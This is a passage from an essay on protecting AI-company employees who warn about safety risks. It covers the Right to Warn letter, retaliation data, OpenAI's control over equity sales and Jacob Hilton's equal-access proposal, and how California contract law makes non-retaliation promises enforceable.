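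Mixed motives are a smaller problem. In the same working paper, 29% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower also involved a lawsuit for wrongful dismissal. The economists could not tell whether these people were fired for complaining internally or went public in revenge for being fired. But a resentful person can still be right about a safety test. Protection would stop the company from punishing the speaker, but the company could still publish its own evidence and explain why the speaker is wrong.

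Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard law professor who represented the signatories for free, compared a right to warn to fire alarms in schools. The comparison is good, but it also shows what the letter lacks. Schools tolerate some false alarms but punish pupils who set one off for fun. None of the letter's four principles requires the speaker to believe the warning honestly or on reasonable grounds, as whistleblower statutes commonly do. Adding that requirement would burden sincere people very little.

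### What a warning costs the person who gives it

Employees who exposed major frauds under their own names usually suffered for it. Dyck and colleagues' working paper covers 27 employee whistleblowers, of whom 37% hid their identity. Among those whose names came out, 82% lost their jobs, quit under pressure or saw their responsibilities change significantly. Many said they had to move to another industry, and often to another town, to escape harassment. As Dey and colleagues point out, this group had only 17 people, so the 82% is 14 people.

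Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, reached a somewhat lower figure. In a random sample of 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers in 15 industries, they found retaliation in 57% to 67% and damage to the whistleblower's career prospects in 43% to 57%. The figures are ranges because some cases lacked information. They acknowledge that their lists favour famous cases in which the whistleblower succeeded.

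Dey and colleagues studied less famous people and found milder long-term effects. Retaliation was common in their sample too. In their lawsuits, more than a third of the whistleblowers said they had been fired, and only 21% reported no retaliation. However, most recovered fairly well. Of 89 whistleblowers whose careers the economists could follow online, 52% moved to a job at least as good as the old one, typically within about a year. Over the following decade, whistleblowers' incomes were 7.3% to 8.6% lower than those of similar colleagues who had not sued, a difference of up to $6,500 a year. This estimate is rough because it relies on typical incomes in the neighbourhoods where people lived.

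Retaliation seems much rarer among workers in general. In a 2011 survey of US workers cited by the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, 22% of those who had reported wrongdoing said they had experienced retaliation. But the survey counted anyone who had reported anything, and most had probably just spoken to a manager. An AI researcher who goes to the press under their own name is more like the people in Dyck and colleagues' sample.

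AI employees also have more to lose than most of these people did. News outlets estimated that Kokotajlo put $1.7 million to $2 million in equity at risk. At $6,500 a year, it would take about 300 years to lose $2 million. The whistleblowers in Dey and colleagues' study could also expect an average reward of about $140,000, which more than covered the typical loss. A researcher who warns of a danger that involves no fraud or other violation can expect no such reward.

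The later careers of the letter's signatories are the best evidence that speaking out can do little harm to a career. Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind, and Saunders and Ziegler now work at Anthropic, according to AIWI. Many employers in the field share the whistleblowers' worries, so speaking out may even help someone get hired. But these signatories were willing to give their names, and all except Nanda had already left the company that might have fired them. The four current OpenAI employees evidently thought it was too risky to give theirs.

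In *The Open Letter*, Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, granted that the signatories might have everything to lose, but thought that if they believed the world was in danger, making it safer should be reward enough. A person who knows of a catastrophic risk may have a duty to reveal it whatever they stand to lose, but that would not excuse the company for imposing the loss. If only people willing to sacrifice most of their wealth speak out, the public will hear fewer warnings than it should.

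### Whether companies suppress warnings or staff already speak freely

The signatories argued that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. That is plausible, but companies also have a reason to want to hear about problems. AIWI's *AI Companies* cites a George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies, which found that companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer serious lawsuits. The correlation doesn't prove that the reports prevented the fines, though it makes sense that they would help. A sensible company would therefore encourage warnings to managers while discouraging warnings to anyone else. Companies have the strongest motive to suppress a warning when acting on it would delay an important product.

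OpenAI's exit agreement showed that developers have the means to silence staff. In October 2026 two researchers who had resigned from Google DeepMind in Britain over Google's military work revealed that their contracts barred them from criticising the company for life. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that one of them, Andreas Kirsch, said he had formally complained about the clause in September and that nothing had changed. After the story came out, an executive told staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who left. The company then removed the restriction on former employees from contracts for new hires but did not change existing contracts. One current employee doubted the clause was enforceable and thought its purpose was to "basically intimidate people".

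Good surveys of AI staff barely exist, so it is hard to say how many people keep quiet as a result. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a poll by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept a concern to themselves in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. More than half had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity or vesting. But the question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so it would include an engineer who didn't challenge a colleague's exaggerated demo. "AI workers" is also a much broader group than the staff of the few companies that train the most capable models. The poll is some evidence that fears about money and reputation keep people quiet in AI jobs, but it doesn't show how often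 this happens at OpenAI or Anthropic.

AIWI has interviewed employees and contractors at those companies, and says a large share did not know about or understand their employer's internal reporting system. One expected using it to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". AIWI campaigns for better protection and gives no figures, so the interviews show only that some insiders feel this way. AIWI has also designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at six leading developers. Respondents do not have to name their employer, which should make them more candid but will rule out comparisons between companies.

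Others might say that AI staff already speak freely. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of companies that build frontier models published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By 2 August, the blogger Willison (2026) cited 1,324 signatures. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It is remarkable that so many people said publicly that their own industry may need to slow down.

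However, signing the letter was not very brave, and the letter mainly shows that employees are allowed to agree with their bosses in public. SmarterX, an AI education company, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it, and that both companies issued statements of support.

An earlier letter in 2026 is better evidence of open dissent. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. Both companies were reportedly negotiating to take over work that Anthropic had refused on those terms, so the signatories were openly opposing a deal their employers seemed to want. But their numbers protected them, since no company can easily fire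 hundreds of engineers at once. An employee who alone knows about a test result doesn't have that protection.

Few industries have senior staff who talk about their employer the way Evan Hubinger has talked about Anthropic, where he leads research on making AI systems do what people intend. When Jacob Coxon resigned from the company in September 2026, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, Hubinger replied publicly, "Jacob is correct here". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence.

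Other Anthropic employees privately agreed with Coxon. "It's what we've all been saying," one wrote in a group chat quoted in The Irish Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026). "It's just public-facing now." If employees express a view that is common inside their company mostly in private chats, they are not yet speaking freely, although some may keep quiet out of loyalty or a dislike of publicity.

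The objection is partly right, because staff at some AI companies can say in public that AI might kill everyone, and even that their employer is unprepared. But none of these examples included non-public evidence about a particular model or decision, which is what the Right to Warn signatories most wanted people to be able to share.

### Why the duty would fall on developers

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that someone should protect these employees, and that could be the government. To show that developers owe the protection, the argument also needs a premise about responsibility. The most natural one is that a company that exposes other people to a serious risk and keeps the evidence to itself must at least not punish someone for telling them. This duty is fairly light, because the company can meet it without stopping its work or agreeing with the warning. It would hold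 even if a good whistleblower law existed, just as a factory's duty not to poison a river does not depend on environmental law.

The last part of the conclusion, that protection must not depend on goodwill, follows from the claim about motive. If a company is most tempted to silence someone when the warning is most damaging, a promise it can withdraw then is worth little. The letter falls short of this argument, because the signatories asked companies to "commit" to four principles but did not say how an employee could enforce them.

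Protection may also do less than its supporters hope. In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave American employees who reported accounting fraud more protection against dismissal. In a working paper by Dyck and colleagues, the share of frauds that employees revealed fell from 18% to 13% afterwards. The number of cases was small and many other rules changed at about the same time, so this tells us little about the Act's effect. But one explanation the economists offer, which fits what AI staff describe, is that protecting someone's current job does not prevent ostracism, stalled promotions or a bad reputation with other employers.

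A company's promise never to punish staff who publish internal material can also harm their colleagues. A research team works better when people can write "I'm not sure this model is safe" in a chat without worrying that it will end up in a newspaper. If they do worry about that, they may stop putting their doubts in writing, and managers would then hear fewer warnings.

The usual reply is that whistleblowers rarely start with the press. According to AIWI, three-quarters of the people who received SEC awards in the period covered by the SEC's 2021 report had first raised their concerns internally. But in the famous cases Beri and Baker studied, half of the whistleblowers made their first report to someone outside the organisation, and over 80% made their last one there. Dey and colleagues found that higher rewards for going to the government did not make people less likely to report internally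 first. None of these studies measured trust between colleagues, so trust could still suffer. The loss is probably modest if public disclosure is a last resort, as the signatories proposed, and private chats at AI companies are already leaking without any promise not to retaliate.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a former employee compares a developer's published safety reports on two models. The newer report omits a test on which the older model did badly, and the former employee writes an article that uses only public facts and calls the company reckless.

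The former employee's article reveals no secrets, and any reader can check its facts, so worries about leaks and false alarms mostly don't apply. But much of the argument for protecting insiders because of what they know doesn't apply either, since an outsider could have written the same article. The former employee's advantage is knowing which missing test matters, which helps the public, though less than new evidence would. The stronger reason for protection is that the company has no good reason to forbid the article. It risks only its reputation, which it can defend by explaining why it dropped the test.

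The letter's principles would protect this person well. The company could not enforce a non-disparagement clause against them or interfere with their vested equity. A current employee who published the same article would have less explicit protection. The principle about criticism mentions agreements and vested benefits but not dismissal, and the only general promise not to retaliate covers people who share confidential information after other processes have failed. The letter therefore protects those people from dismissal more clearly than it protects employees who criticize the company without revealing secrets, although a company that "allows" staff to raise concerns in public presumably should not fire them for it.

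In the other case, a researcher's test showed that a new model would plan cyberattacks, and the company released it with safeguards the researcher distrusts. The researcher's warning depends on that test result, which is confidential.

Under the letter's principles, the researcher must try the company's anonymous route to the board, regulators and independent experts before going public, unless the company has no adequate route. Anonymity may not help much, though. If only five people saw the result, the company can guess who reported it, however good the software is.

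Suppose the board replies within a week that it has considered the test, thinks the safeguards are good enough and will keep the model on sale. The researcher and the board would then disagree about whether the process had failed. The signatories set no deadline and did not say who decides whether it has. If the company decides, the protection depends on its goodwill, and if the researcher decides, the requirement to try other channels first means very little. The best judge would probably be the independent organisation that the signatories already wanted to receive such reports, but they did not give it that role.

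If the researcher goes public, they should say that the model failed a serious test and that the company released it anyway, but withhold the prompts. By Saunders's definitions, the result is confidential but not a trade secret, since it would not help anyone copy the model. The company could still deny the story, and readers could not check it without the dangerous details. An outside evaluator could examine those details in private and confirm the result. METR and Redwood did something similar after the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI had invited them. An evaluator that confirmed a leak against a company's wishes would risk its access to that company's next model.

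## Hilton's proposal and the company's control over equity sales

The Right to Warn signatories asked AI companies for commitments but did not say how an employee could enforce them. One signatory, Jacob Hilton, had made a narrower request eleven days earlier. In a thread on X on 24 May 2024, he asked OpenAI for a legally enforceable guarantee that former employees would always be able to sell their equity on equal terms.

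### The thread of 24 May 2024

Hilton had left OpenAI a little over a year before he wrote the thread. In the opening post, reproduced in Hetzner's (2024) *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, he said he had signed the non-disparagement agreement "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's oppressive gag orders silenced ex-employees until now, two more speak out*, he left on a positive note and did not intend to criticise the company. But the contract disappointed him, because he thought it did not fit a company that promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Since OpenAI had given him such an agreement, he assumed it had given one to almost everyone who left.

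OpenAI had released Hilton from the agreement the day before, but he thought the main problem remained. OpenAI had promised never to take vested equity, and repeated this in a memo that CNBC saw. That promise covered ownership of the units but did not guarantee that owners could sell them. Hilton pointed out that OpenAI could still stop people from selling, which would make their equity effectively worthless for an unknown length of time.

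OpenAI responded that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. Hilton believed the company meant what it said. But it had already used access to sales to intimidate people, so he thought many former employees would still be too scared to speak.

Hilton called for a binding commitment to non-retaliation, and invited OpenAI to tell former employees directly that they would always have equal access to equity sales. He wrote that the public should not expect candour from them until the company did so. That was a little too strong. Only a few former employees criticised OpenAI publicly, but one of them, Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research there for almost five years, did so that same week.

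Equal access is the cleverer part of the proposal because it would be much easier to enforce than a general promise not to retaliate. Someone who claims retaliation usually has to prove the company's motive, and the company will have another explanation. Under a right to equal access, they would only have to show that they could not sell when other holders could, whatever the company's reason. However, equal access protects only people who hold equity, and only against one kind of punishment.

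Around the end of May, Hilton wrote that most of the controversy over the exit agreement was moot because OpenAI had retracted it. He said there might still be "some legal ambiguity and additional avenues for retaliation", but he was optimistic that the company would soon resolve them. He gave these problems as one reason so few people had announced their release.

### How a company can punish someone without taking a share

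OpenAI's staff could cash out their equity only through sales the company arranged or approved. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024) draws on internal documents and interviews to describe how the company ran these sales. By June 2024 there had been three rounds, in mid-2021, spring 2023 and the winter of 2023–24.

The simplest punishment is to exclude someone from equity sales, as OpenAI threatened to do to the man who hired a lawyer and declined to sign. He told Vox that the company had a "legal retaliation toolbox". Signing did not fully remove the threat, because sellers also had to comply with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI", so the company could decide for itself whether a critical blog post had broken a policy.

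A company can exclude someone from an equity sale just by leaving their name off a list, whereas confiscating equity requires a visible act that the owner can challenge. The excluded person keeps all their equity, so the company can truthfully say that it has never taken anyone's vested equity.

A company can also let people sell but limit the amount. In at least two of OpenAI's rounds, former employees could sell up to $2 million each, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. If a company holds one sale a year at a constant price, a current employee with $10 million of units can sell everything at once, while a former employee with the same amount needs five sales over four years. At a discount rate of 15% a year, those five payments are worth about $7.7 million at the time of the first sale. The lower limit therefore costs the former employee about $2.3 million, though it would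 cost nothing to someone with only $2 million to sell.

Former employees also typically sold months after current ones. OpenAI said it did not want to delay the sale for current employees, and wanted to know how much they would sell before it committed to terms for former ones. This is a reasonable way to manage limited money from buyers, but it gives former employees lower priority.

A third group, people who had left for a competitor, sold outside tender offers, directly to OpenAI or to investors it had approved in advance.

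Someone shut out of these sales might look for a private buyer or give the units to charity, but transfer restrictions can block both. OpenAI had held "donation rounds", in which current employees could donate some of their vested equity and get a tax benefit, but it told staff that future rounds would probably be for active employees only. This could matter a lot to a researcher who joined the company planning to give most of the money away.

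Finally, a company can reserve the right to buy the equity back. Under the documents for Aestas, the holding company for OpenAI's staff equity, the company could redeem a former employee's interest at any time, at its own discretion, for its "Fair Market Value". Someone who badly needs cash might welcome a forced sale, but even at a fair price the holder loses all later growth, and the company can time the sale just before the price rises.

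Former employees had a more basic worry, that OpenAI could buy them out for nothing. Each time they received units, they had to send the US tax authority a form stating that the grant's fair market value was $0, and they asked whether OpenAI could use the same figure as the sale price. It probably could not, since a value for tax purposes on the day of the grant is a poor guide to what the units are worth years later. OpenAI said it had never required anyone to sell at $0. Still, former employees with millions of dollars at stake would not want to depend on how an arbitrator interpreted "fair market value".

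### What the threat costs

In an invented example, a former employee holds $2 million of vested units and could sell all of them in the next tender offer. They are thinking of publishing an article that criticises the company, and believe there is a 20% chance that the company would respond by excluding them from sales for five years. They discount future money at 15% a year and, for now, assume that the price of the units stays the same.

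If they have to wait five years, the $2 million is worth

$2,000,000 ÷ 1.15⁵ ≈ $994,000

to them today. The delay therefore costs about $1 million. Since they think there is a one-in-five chance of it happening, the threat costs them about $200,000 in expectation.

A 20% chance of losing the units altogether would cost $400,000, so a five-year exclusion is half as bad as confiscation, even though the company takes no units. Exclusion is also a more believable threat, because a company may have to win a legal fight to take equity back but can exclude someone from a sale just by not inviting them.

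The result depends heavily on the assumed price growth. If the holder expects the units to gain 10% a year in value, the delay costs about $400,000 and the threat only $80,000. If they expect growth of more than 15%, waiting costs them nothing on average. Someone whom OpenAI had barred from selling in June 2024, when it was valued at over $80 billion, would probably be richer as a result, because the price has risen sharply since.

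I think exclusion can still be harmful, because a person with most of their savings in one company cannot know that the price will rise, and may need money for a house or a tax bill before they can sell. The 15% rate is meant to reflect that risk.

A binding promise would make exclusion less likely. If it cut the holder's estimate of that chance from 20% to 2%, the expected cost of publishing would fall from about $200,000 to about $20,000, assuming a constant share price.

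### OpenAI's rules since June 2024

In late May 2024 a former employee emailed OpenAI to ask whether it would exclude anyone from tender offers "under any circumstances", and if so, under which ones. He wrote that until they knew, he and others could not feel safe from OpenAI using their vested equity to retaliate against them. He had received no answer by the time he spoke to CNBC, though OpenAI said it was replying to individual inquiries.

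The company responded publicly on 10 June that "all eligible current and former employees" had been offered chances to sell at the same price, regardless of where they worked or what they had signed. This was compatible with nearly all of the former employees' complaints, because a former employee could get the same price as a current one while selling a fifth as much, months later. The statement also covered only "eligible" people, and OpenAI decided who was eligible.

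OpenAI relented two weeks later. CNBC (2024) reported on 24 June that the company would treat current and former employees the same in its annual tender offers. According to Real Estate Rhythms' *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies*, a short summary of that report, the change included people who now worked at competitors, and OpenAI also removed the provision that let it force people to sell. It announced the changes through the software that staff use to manage their equity.

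Later sales fit the new policy. *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees* (Goldman, 2024) reports that about 400 current and former employees could sell up to $10 million each to the Japanese investor SoftBank in December 2024. That was five times the old limit for former employees. The much larger sales of 2025 and 2026 were also open to former employees. OpenAI eventually relaxed its rules on donations too. FeedBagel's *OpenAI Allows Employees to Donate Equity to Charity After Policy Change* describes an email inviting current and former employees with eligible shares to take part.

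Within a month of his thread, Hilton had most of what he wanted, but it was unclear whether equity holders had a contractual right to the new policies. Without one, a company can reverse a policy as easily as it adopted it. Removing the repurchase provision was probably the more durable change, since OpenAI would have to restore the provision before using it.

### Four ways to lose equity, and Jacob Coxon

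People often say that a whistleblower "gave up their equity", which can mean four quite different things.

The company might take back vested equity, as OpenAI threatened to do to Daniel Kokotajlo. This is the clearest wrong of the four, because the person has already done the work. A promise never to cancel vested units would address this.

Even if the company promises not to cancel the person's vested equity, it may still prevent them from selling it, so Hilton also asked for equal access to liquidity.

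An employee who leaves also loses any unvested equity. If they resign, this is normally how vesting works, whatever their reason for leaving. If the company fires them for raising a concern, the lost equity is part of the harm, and a fair remedy should include it. The loss can be especially large for new staff, who traditionally receive nothing if they leave within their first year. OpenAI cut this waiting period to six months in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was ending it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). The stated aim was to encourage new employees to take risks, but the change should also slightly reduce how much equity they lose if they object to something and leave.

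Last, the company could give an employee who stays less new equity, or none. This is the hardest form of retaliation to detect, because managers have wide discretion over grants and a smaller one looks just like a judgment about performance. Equal access to sales does not help, because the employee never receives the withheld equity. Only the broader promise not to retaliate would cover this case, and the employee would have to prove the motive.

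Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, before his stock there vested, so he lost it under the ordinary rules. This was a real sacrifice, particularly with a stock-market listing only two months away, but Anthropic did not impose it as a punishment for what he said. Neither of Hilton's requests would have saved the stock. Because none of it had vested, the company had nothing to take back or stop him from selling.

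Coxon still held equity in OpenAI, which he had also accused of gambling with people's lives. OpenAI therefore had more financial power over him than its rival, from which he had just resigned. OpenAI's rules in early 2024 would have allowed it to exclude him from its tender offers or buy him out against his will. The policy it adopted that June should let him sell like anyone else, but his protection depends on whether that policy binds the company.

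His case also shows a pressure that Hilton's proposal doesn't address. An employee who becomes alarmed in September, with a large block of stock due to vest in December, has a strong reason to stay silent until it vests. A company could let people who resign over safety keep vesting for a while, but it would need a way to distinguish them from people who were leaving anyway and cited safety to get the money.

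### Objections to guaranteed access

Companies have good reasons to choose who sells. Buyers may want only a limited amount of stock, and a company may prefer to reward the people who still work there. OpenAI also had a reason to separate people who had joined competitors from other sellers. It said the law required it to share certain information with everyone in the same tender offer, and that in past rounds this had included detailed financial data and unannounced terms of its deals with Microsoft. OpenAI would understandably not want to send that to someone at Anthropic, or to someone who had just leaked a document to a newspaper.

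But these are reasons for general rules, which Hilton's proposal allows. A company could cap everyone's sales at the same amount, or require everyone to have held their shares for two years, as OpenAI did in 2025. It could run a separate sale for people who should not see sensitive information, as long as they got the same price and limit as everyone else at about the same time. It could not decide case by case. OpenAI's own change of policy suggests that it can manage without that power.

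A determined company could still get around an equal-access rule by writing sale terms that look neutral but exclude a particular critic, or by paying current staff generous cash bonuses instead of holding a sale. Equal access would still make retaliation harder, because the company would usually have to hurt many loyal former employees to hurt one critic.

Lawyers disagreed about how unusual OpenAI's original rules were. Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that the company seemed to be "playing hardball" but that private companies generally have a lot of discretion over equity sales. Another lawyer saw a "plausible argument" that OpenAI was penalising people for working at competitors, which a new federal rule was about to forbid. A court struck down that rule before it took effect, although California has long banned non-compete agreements. This argument helps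 employees who join a rival company but does little for those who talk to a journalist.

A second objection is that the danger is mostly imaginary, because former employees have been able to take part in most sales. HR Reporter's *AI liquidity* cites an estimate that early employees and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic sold about $14 billion of shares in the five years to June 2026, with both companies repeatedly including former staff. Some former employees have also openly opposed OpenAI since the rules changed. In April 2025 twelve of them, including Hilton and Kokotajlo, asked to submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. One of them, Todor Markov, told Fortune (2025) that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity.

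This is decent evidence that the fear has eased, at least among people who were already willing to criticise the company. It is weaker evidence that a promise is unnecessary, because the total value of the sales does not show whether a company left out a few particular people. If OpenAI does not intend to exclude critics, a binding promise would have little downside for it beyond the occasional lawsuit from someone unhappy with the terms of a sale.

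The proposal cannot protect employees who hold a large stake in a company from losing money when a warning hurts the company. Markov said he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won, because anything that lowered the value of OpenAI's equity would hurt his own finances. That would be true even if OpenAI treated him perfectly. Employees in his position can avoid the risk only by selling their equity, because a promise of non-retaliation does not cover a fall in its value.

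Equal access to share sales would not protect people without equity, who need protection against being fired or blacklisted instead. Contractors and junior staff may have little or no equity, so some people may also find it odd to worry about whether millionaires can sell their shares. But equal access would not force a company to hold sales or give anyone more shares, so it would not make wealthy shareholders richer than the company had planned.

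Letting rich employees sell their equity also benefits the public, because it makes them harder to threaten. Beth Barnes, for example, became harder to threaten when she sold her OpenAI equity. A former employee who has sold none is in a much weaker position.

### What a stock-market listing changes

Once a company's shares trade on a stock exchange, former employees can sell their vested shares through an ordinary broker without the company's invitation. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 should therefore remove most of the leverage that worried Hilton, at least over people who already hold its vested stock.

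This does not usually happen on the first day. Before a listing, the banks that run it normally ask existing shareholders to agree not to sell for a set period, called a lock-up. Lock-ups traditionally last 180 days, which for shares that began trading on 19 November 2026 would run until 18 May 2027. Companies often let staff sell some of their shares sooner, such as after the first quarterly results. Former employees have usually agreed to similar restrictions in their equity contracts.

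For a critic, the most important term of a lock-up is who can grant exceptions. The company can't single anyone out if everyone may sell on the same dates, but if it and its banks can release chosen shareholders early, they have some of the power OpenAI had over its tender offers, though for months instead of years. In the invented example, a six-month delay would cost the holder of $2 million about $135,000. A 20% chance of that delay would cost about $27,000, compared with $200,000 for the same chance of a five-year exclusion.

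A stock market listing does not protect unvested equity or stop a manager from withholding grants. It would not have helped Coxon, who had no vested Anthropic stock to sell and whose OpenAI equity still depended on OpenAI's equity sales. A listed company could also still cancel vested stock if a contract allowed it.

Listing makes insider trading law a more pressing problem for whistleblowers. The law generally forbids people to sell shares while they hold important non-public information that they obtained in confidence. A former employee who knows that a model failed a serious safety test may therefore be unable to sell their shares before speaking out. They would have to wait until the news was public, through their own warning or some other way, and the share price might have fallen by then.

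## What makes a promise not to retaliate legally enforceable

In June 2024 OpenAI announced that it would treat current and former employees the same in its share sales. If it left a critic out of the next sale, the critic could accuse OpenAI of breaking its promise, but whether the critic could enforce that promise would depend on its legal form.

A company can use a public statement, an internal policy or a contract to promise not to retaliate, and a legislature can impose the same duty by statute. The form the duty takes determines who can enforce it, where, and what they can win.

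| Form | Who can enforce it | Where | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Normally nobody, though a person who relied on it may have a claim | Court or arbitration | The loss that relying on it caused |
| Company policy | The company; employees only if the policy has become part of their contract | Internal investigation; otherwise court or arbitration | Discipline for the manager responsible; otherwise money |
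| Contract term | The people who made the contract | Court, or arbitration if they agreed to it | Lost pay and equity |
| Statute | The workers it covers, and often a government agency | Court or agency, sometimes arbitration | Whatever the statute provides, such as reinstatement, back pay or penalties |

A contract can sometimes protect an employee better than a statute, because it can cover any speech the two sides agree on, including disclosures to the press, which statutes often leave out. But a contract generally binds only the parties to it, and its remedies are weaker than a statute's. California courts will not order an employer to reinstate an employee for breach of contract, and they rarely award damages for emotional distress or punitive damages.

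### The release emails of 2024

When OpenAI withdrew its exit agreement in May 2024, it sent former employees differently worded emails, which some of them compared in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. In one version, the company wrote that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". In another, sent to a man who had worked there in 2017 and had no equity, it wrote that it "is releasing you from any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision". OpenAI told Beth Barnes that it would release her from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation provisions in the General Release, and that it did not intend to enforce such provisions in other documents she had signed.

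A statement that the company does not intend to enforce the agreement covers all of it, including the duty to keep its terms secret, but leaves every promise in the agreement in place. The company could change its mind. The contract also passes to OpenAI's successors, so a future owner might decide to enforce it. Someone who published a critical article because of the email would have a decent defence if OpenAI sued, since a court would disapprove of a company that told people to ignore a contract and then punished them for doing so. But they would still have to make that argument, possibly at their own expense.

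The release is narrower because it ends only the two promises it names and leaves the recipient bound by the rest, including the promise of secrecy. It is also stronger because, under California's Civil Code, a written release extinguishes an obligation even if the person released gives nothing in return.

Barnes thought the legal status of her email was unclear, because paragraph 19 of OpenAI's General Release allows changes only "by a writing signed by the Parties". This requirement is probably less of a problem than it looks. A company that gives up one of its own rights is not obviously amending the contract, and the same paragraph mentions waivers without requiring both parties to sign them. OpenAI would also have to argue that its own emailed release was invalid because it had not signed it properly. Still, nobody with millions of dollars at stake should have to depend on these arguments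 when both sides could sign a one-page release.

Even a perfect release only helps a former employee defend themselves if OpenAI sues them for criticising it. It doesn't protect them if OpenAI leaves them out of a share sale or a manager warns a prospective employer against hiring them. For that, they would need a promise about how the company will treat them in future, and neither wording provides one.

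In 2026, Google DeepMind staff wanted the company to remove its lifetime ban on criticism from existing contracts, not just leave it unenforced, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*.

### When a policy becomes a contract

AI companies make most of their promises to staff in policies, which the companies can change. An employee can enforce a policy only if it has become part of a contract. For most of the leading developers, California law governs when that happens.

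Like any contract, the promise needs consideration, and current employees can provide it by continuing to work, as the California Supreme Court explained in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000). Former employees cannot, and their past work generally does not count. This is a serious weakness in the promises OpenAI made to people who had already left. The company could fix it by paying them a small sum or asking for a new promise in return, such as taking certain concerns to a regulator before the press. A promise to keep secrets they must already keep would not be enough.

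A company's policy can become a contract term even if nobody calls it one. John Guz had worked for the engineering company Bechtel for more than 20 years when it closed his unit and dismissed him. Bechtel had never expressly promised him job security, and under one of its policies it could terminate employees at its option. But other policies set out the steps it would take before firing someone for poor performance. In *Guz v. Bechtel* (2000), the California Supreme Court held that a disclaimer like Bechtel's is evidence of whether a company's policies are binding, but is not conclusive. When a company distributes formal policies to its staff, a court may infer that it intended employees to rely on them as terms of employment.

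Guz still lost much of his case, because nothing in the policies stopped Bechtel from closing a whole unit for any reason. His long service and good reviews did not create a promise either. A court will enforce only what the company promised. However, the judges in *Guz* noted that an employer can limit its right to dismiss people in some situations and keep it in others. A promise about safety warnings would need only this kind of partial limit.

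A signed at-will agreement is a bigger obstacle to enforcing a promise than a disclaimer in a handbook. In the California Supreme Court case *Dore v. Arnold Worldwide*, the employee conceded that a clear at-will term in his signed contract would defeat any earlier or simultaneous implied promise to dismiss him only for good cause. The court found that the term was clear, and he lost. An AI researcher might argue that their case is different, because a promise not to fire people for one particular reason is much narrower, and the company may have made it years after the researcher joined. But many at-will agreements allow changes only in a document signed by a senior officer.

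Disclaimers can also backfire on the company. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a guide from a law firm that advises employers, warns that the phrase "this policy is not a contract" can have unintended consequences in California. The 2023 edition cites a 2012 case in which a court refused to enforce an arbitration clause because it was in a handbook that disclaimed being a contract.

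Even if an employee shows that a policy has become a contract term, the company may still be able to withdraw it. In 1986 Pacific Bell promised its managers that it would find them other posts if it eliminated their jobs, as long as no change materially affected its business plan. In October 1991 it announced that the policy would end the following April. It never tried to prove in court that such a change had happened. The judges in *Asmus* still ruled for the company, four to three, holding that an employer may end a policy of indefinite duration after a reasonable time, on reasonable notice, if it does not interfere with vested benefits.

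Arizona's highest court had taken the opposite view the year before. It worried that an employer could change its policy and fire someone under the new terms on the same day, which is what a whistleblower would fear. California's requirement of reasonable notice should prevent a same-day change and firing, and an employee who has already spoken could argue that the old promise still protects them. But the court in *Asmus* did not decide that question, and after a few months' notice the company could retaliate against anyone who spoke later.

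When there is no contract, an employee may be able to use promissory estoppel. It lets a court enforce a clear promise if the promisor should have expected someone to rely on it, and that person reasonably did so and lost out as a result. In a 1958 California case, a builder based its bid for a school on a paving company's price of about $7,100. The paving company then refused to do the work, so the builder had to pay someone else about $10,900. The court made the paving company pay the difference, even though the builder had given nothing in return for the company's offer.

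OpenAI's promise in May 2024 never to take vested equity is definite enough to support a promissory estoppel claim. A former employee who read it, published a critical article because of it, and then lost their vested equity would have a good case. Someone who would have accepted the risk and published anyway would have a weaker one, because they did not rely on the promise. A vaguer statement, such as OpenAI's remark that it did not expect its practices on share sales to change, would not help either of them much.

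### Arbitration

An employee with a good claim may never get to argue it in court. Anyone who submits a job application under OpenAI's *Arbitration Agreement* agrees that a private arbitrator will decide nearly all later disputes, including claims about whistleblowing, retaliation and breach of contract. Employees can still complain to government agencies, and the agreement excludes a few claims, such as those under Sarbanes-Oxley that federal law exempts from such agreements.

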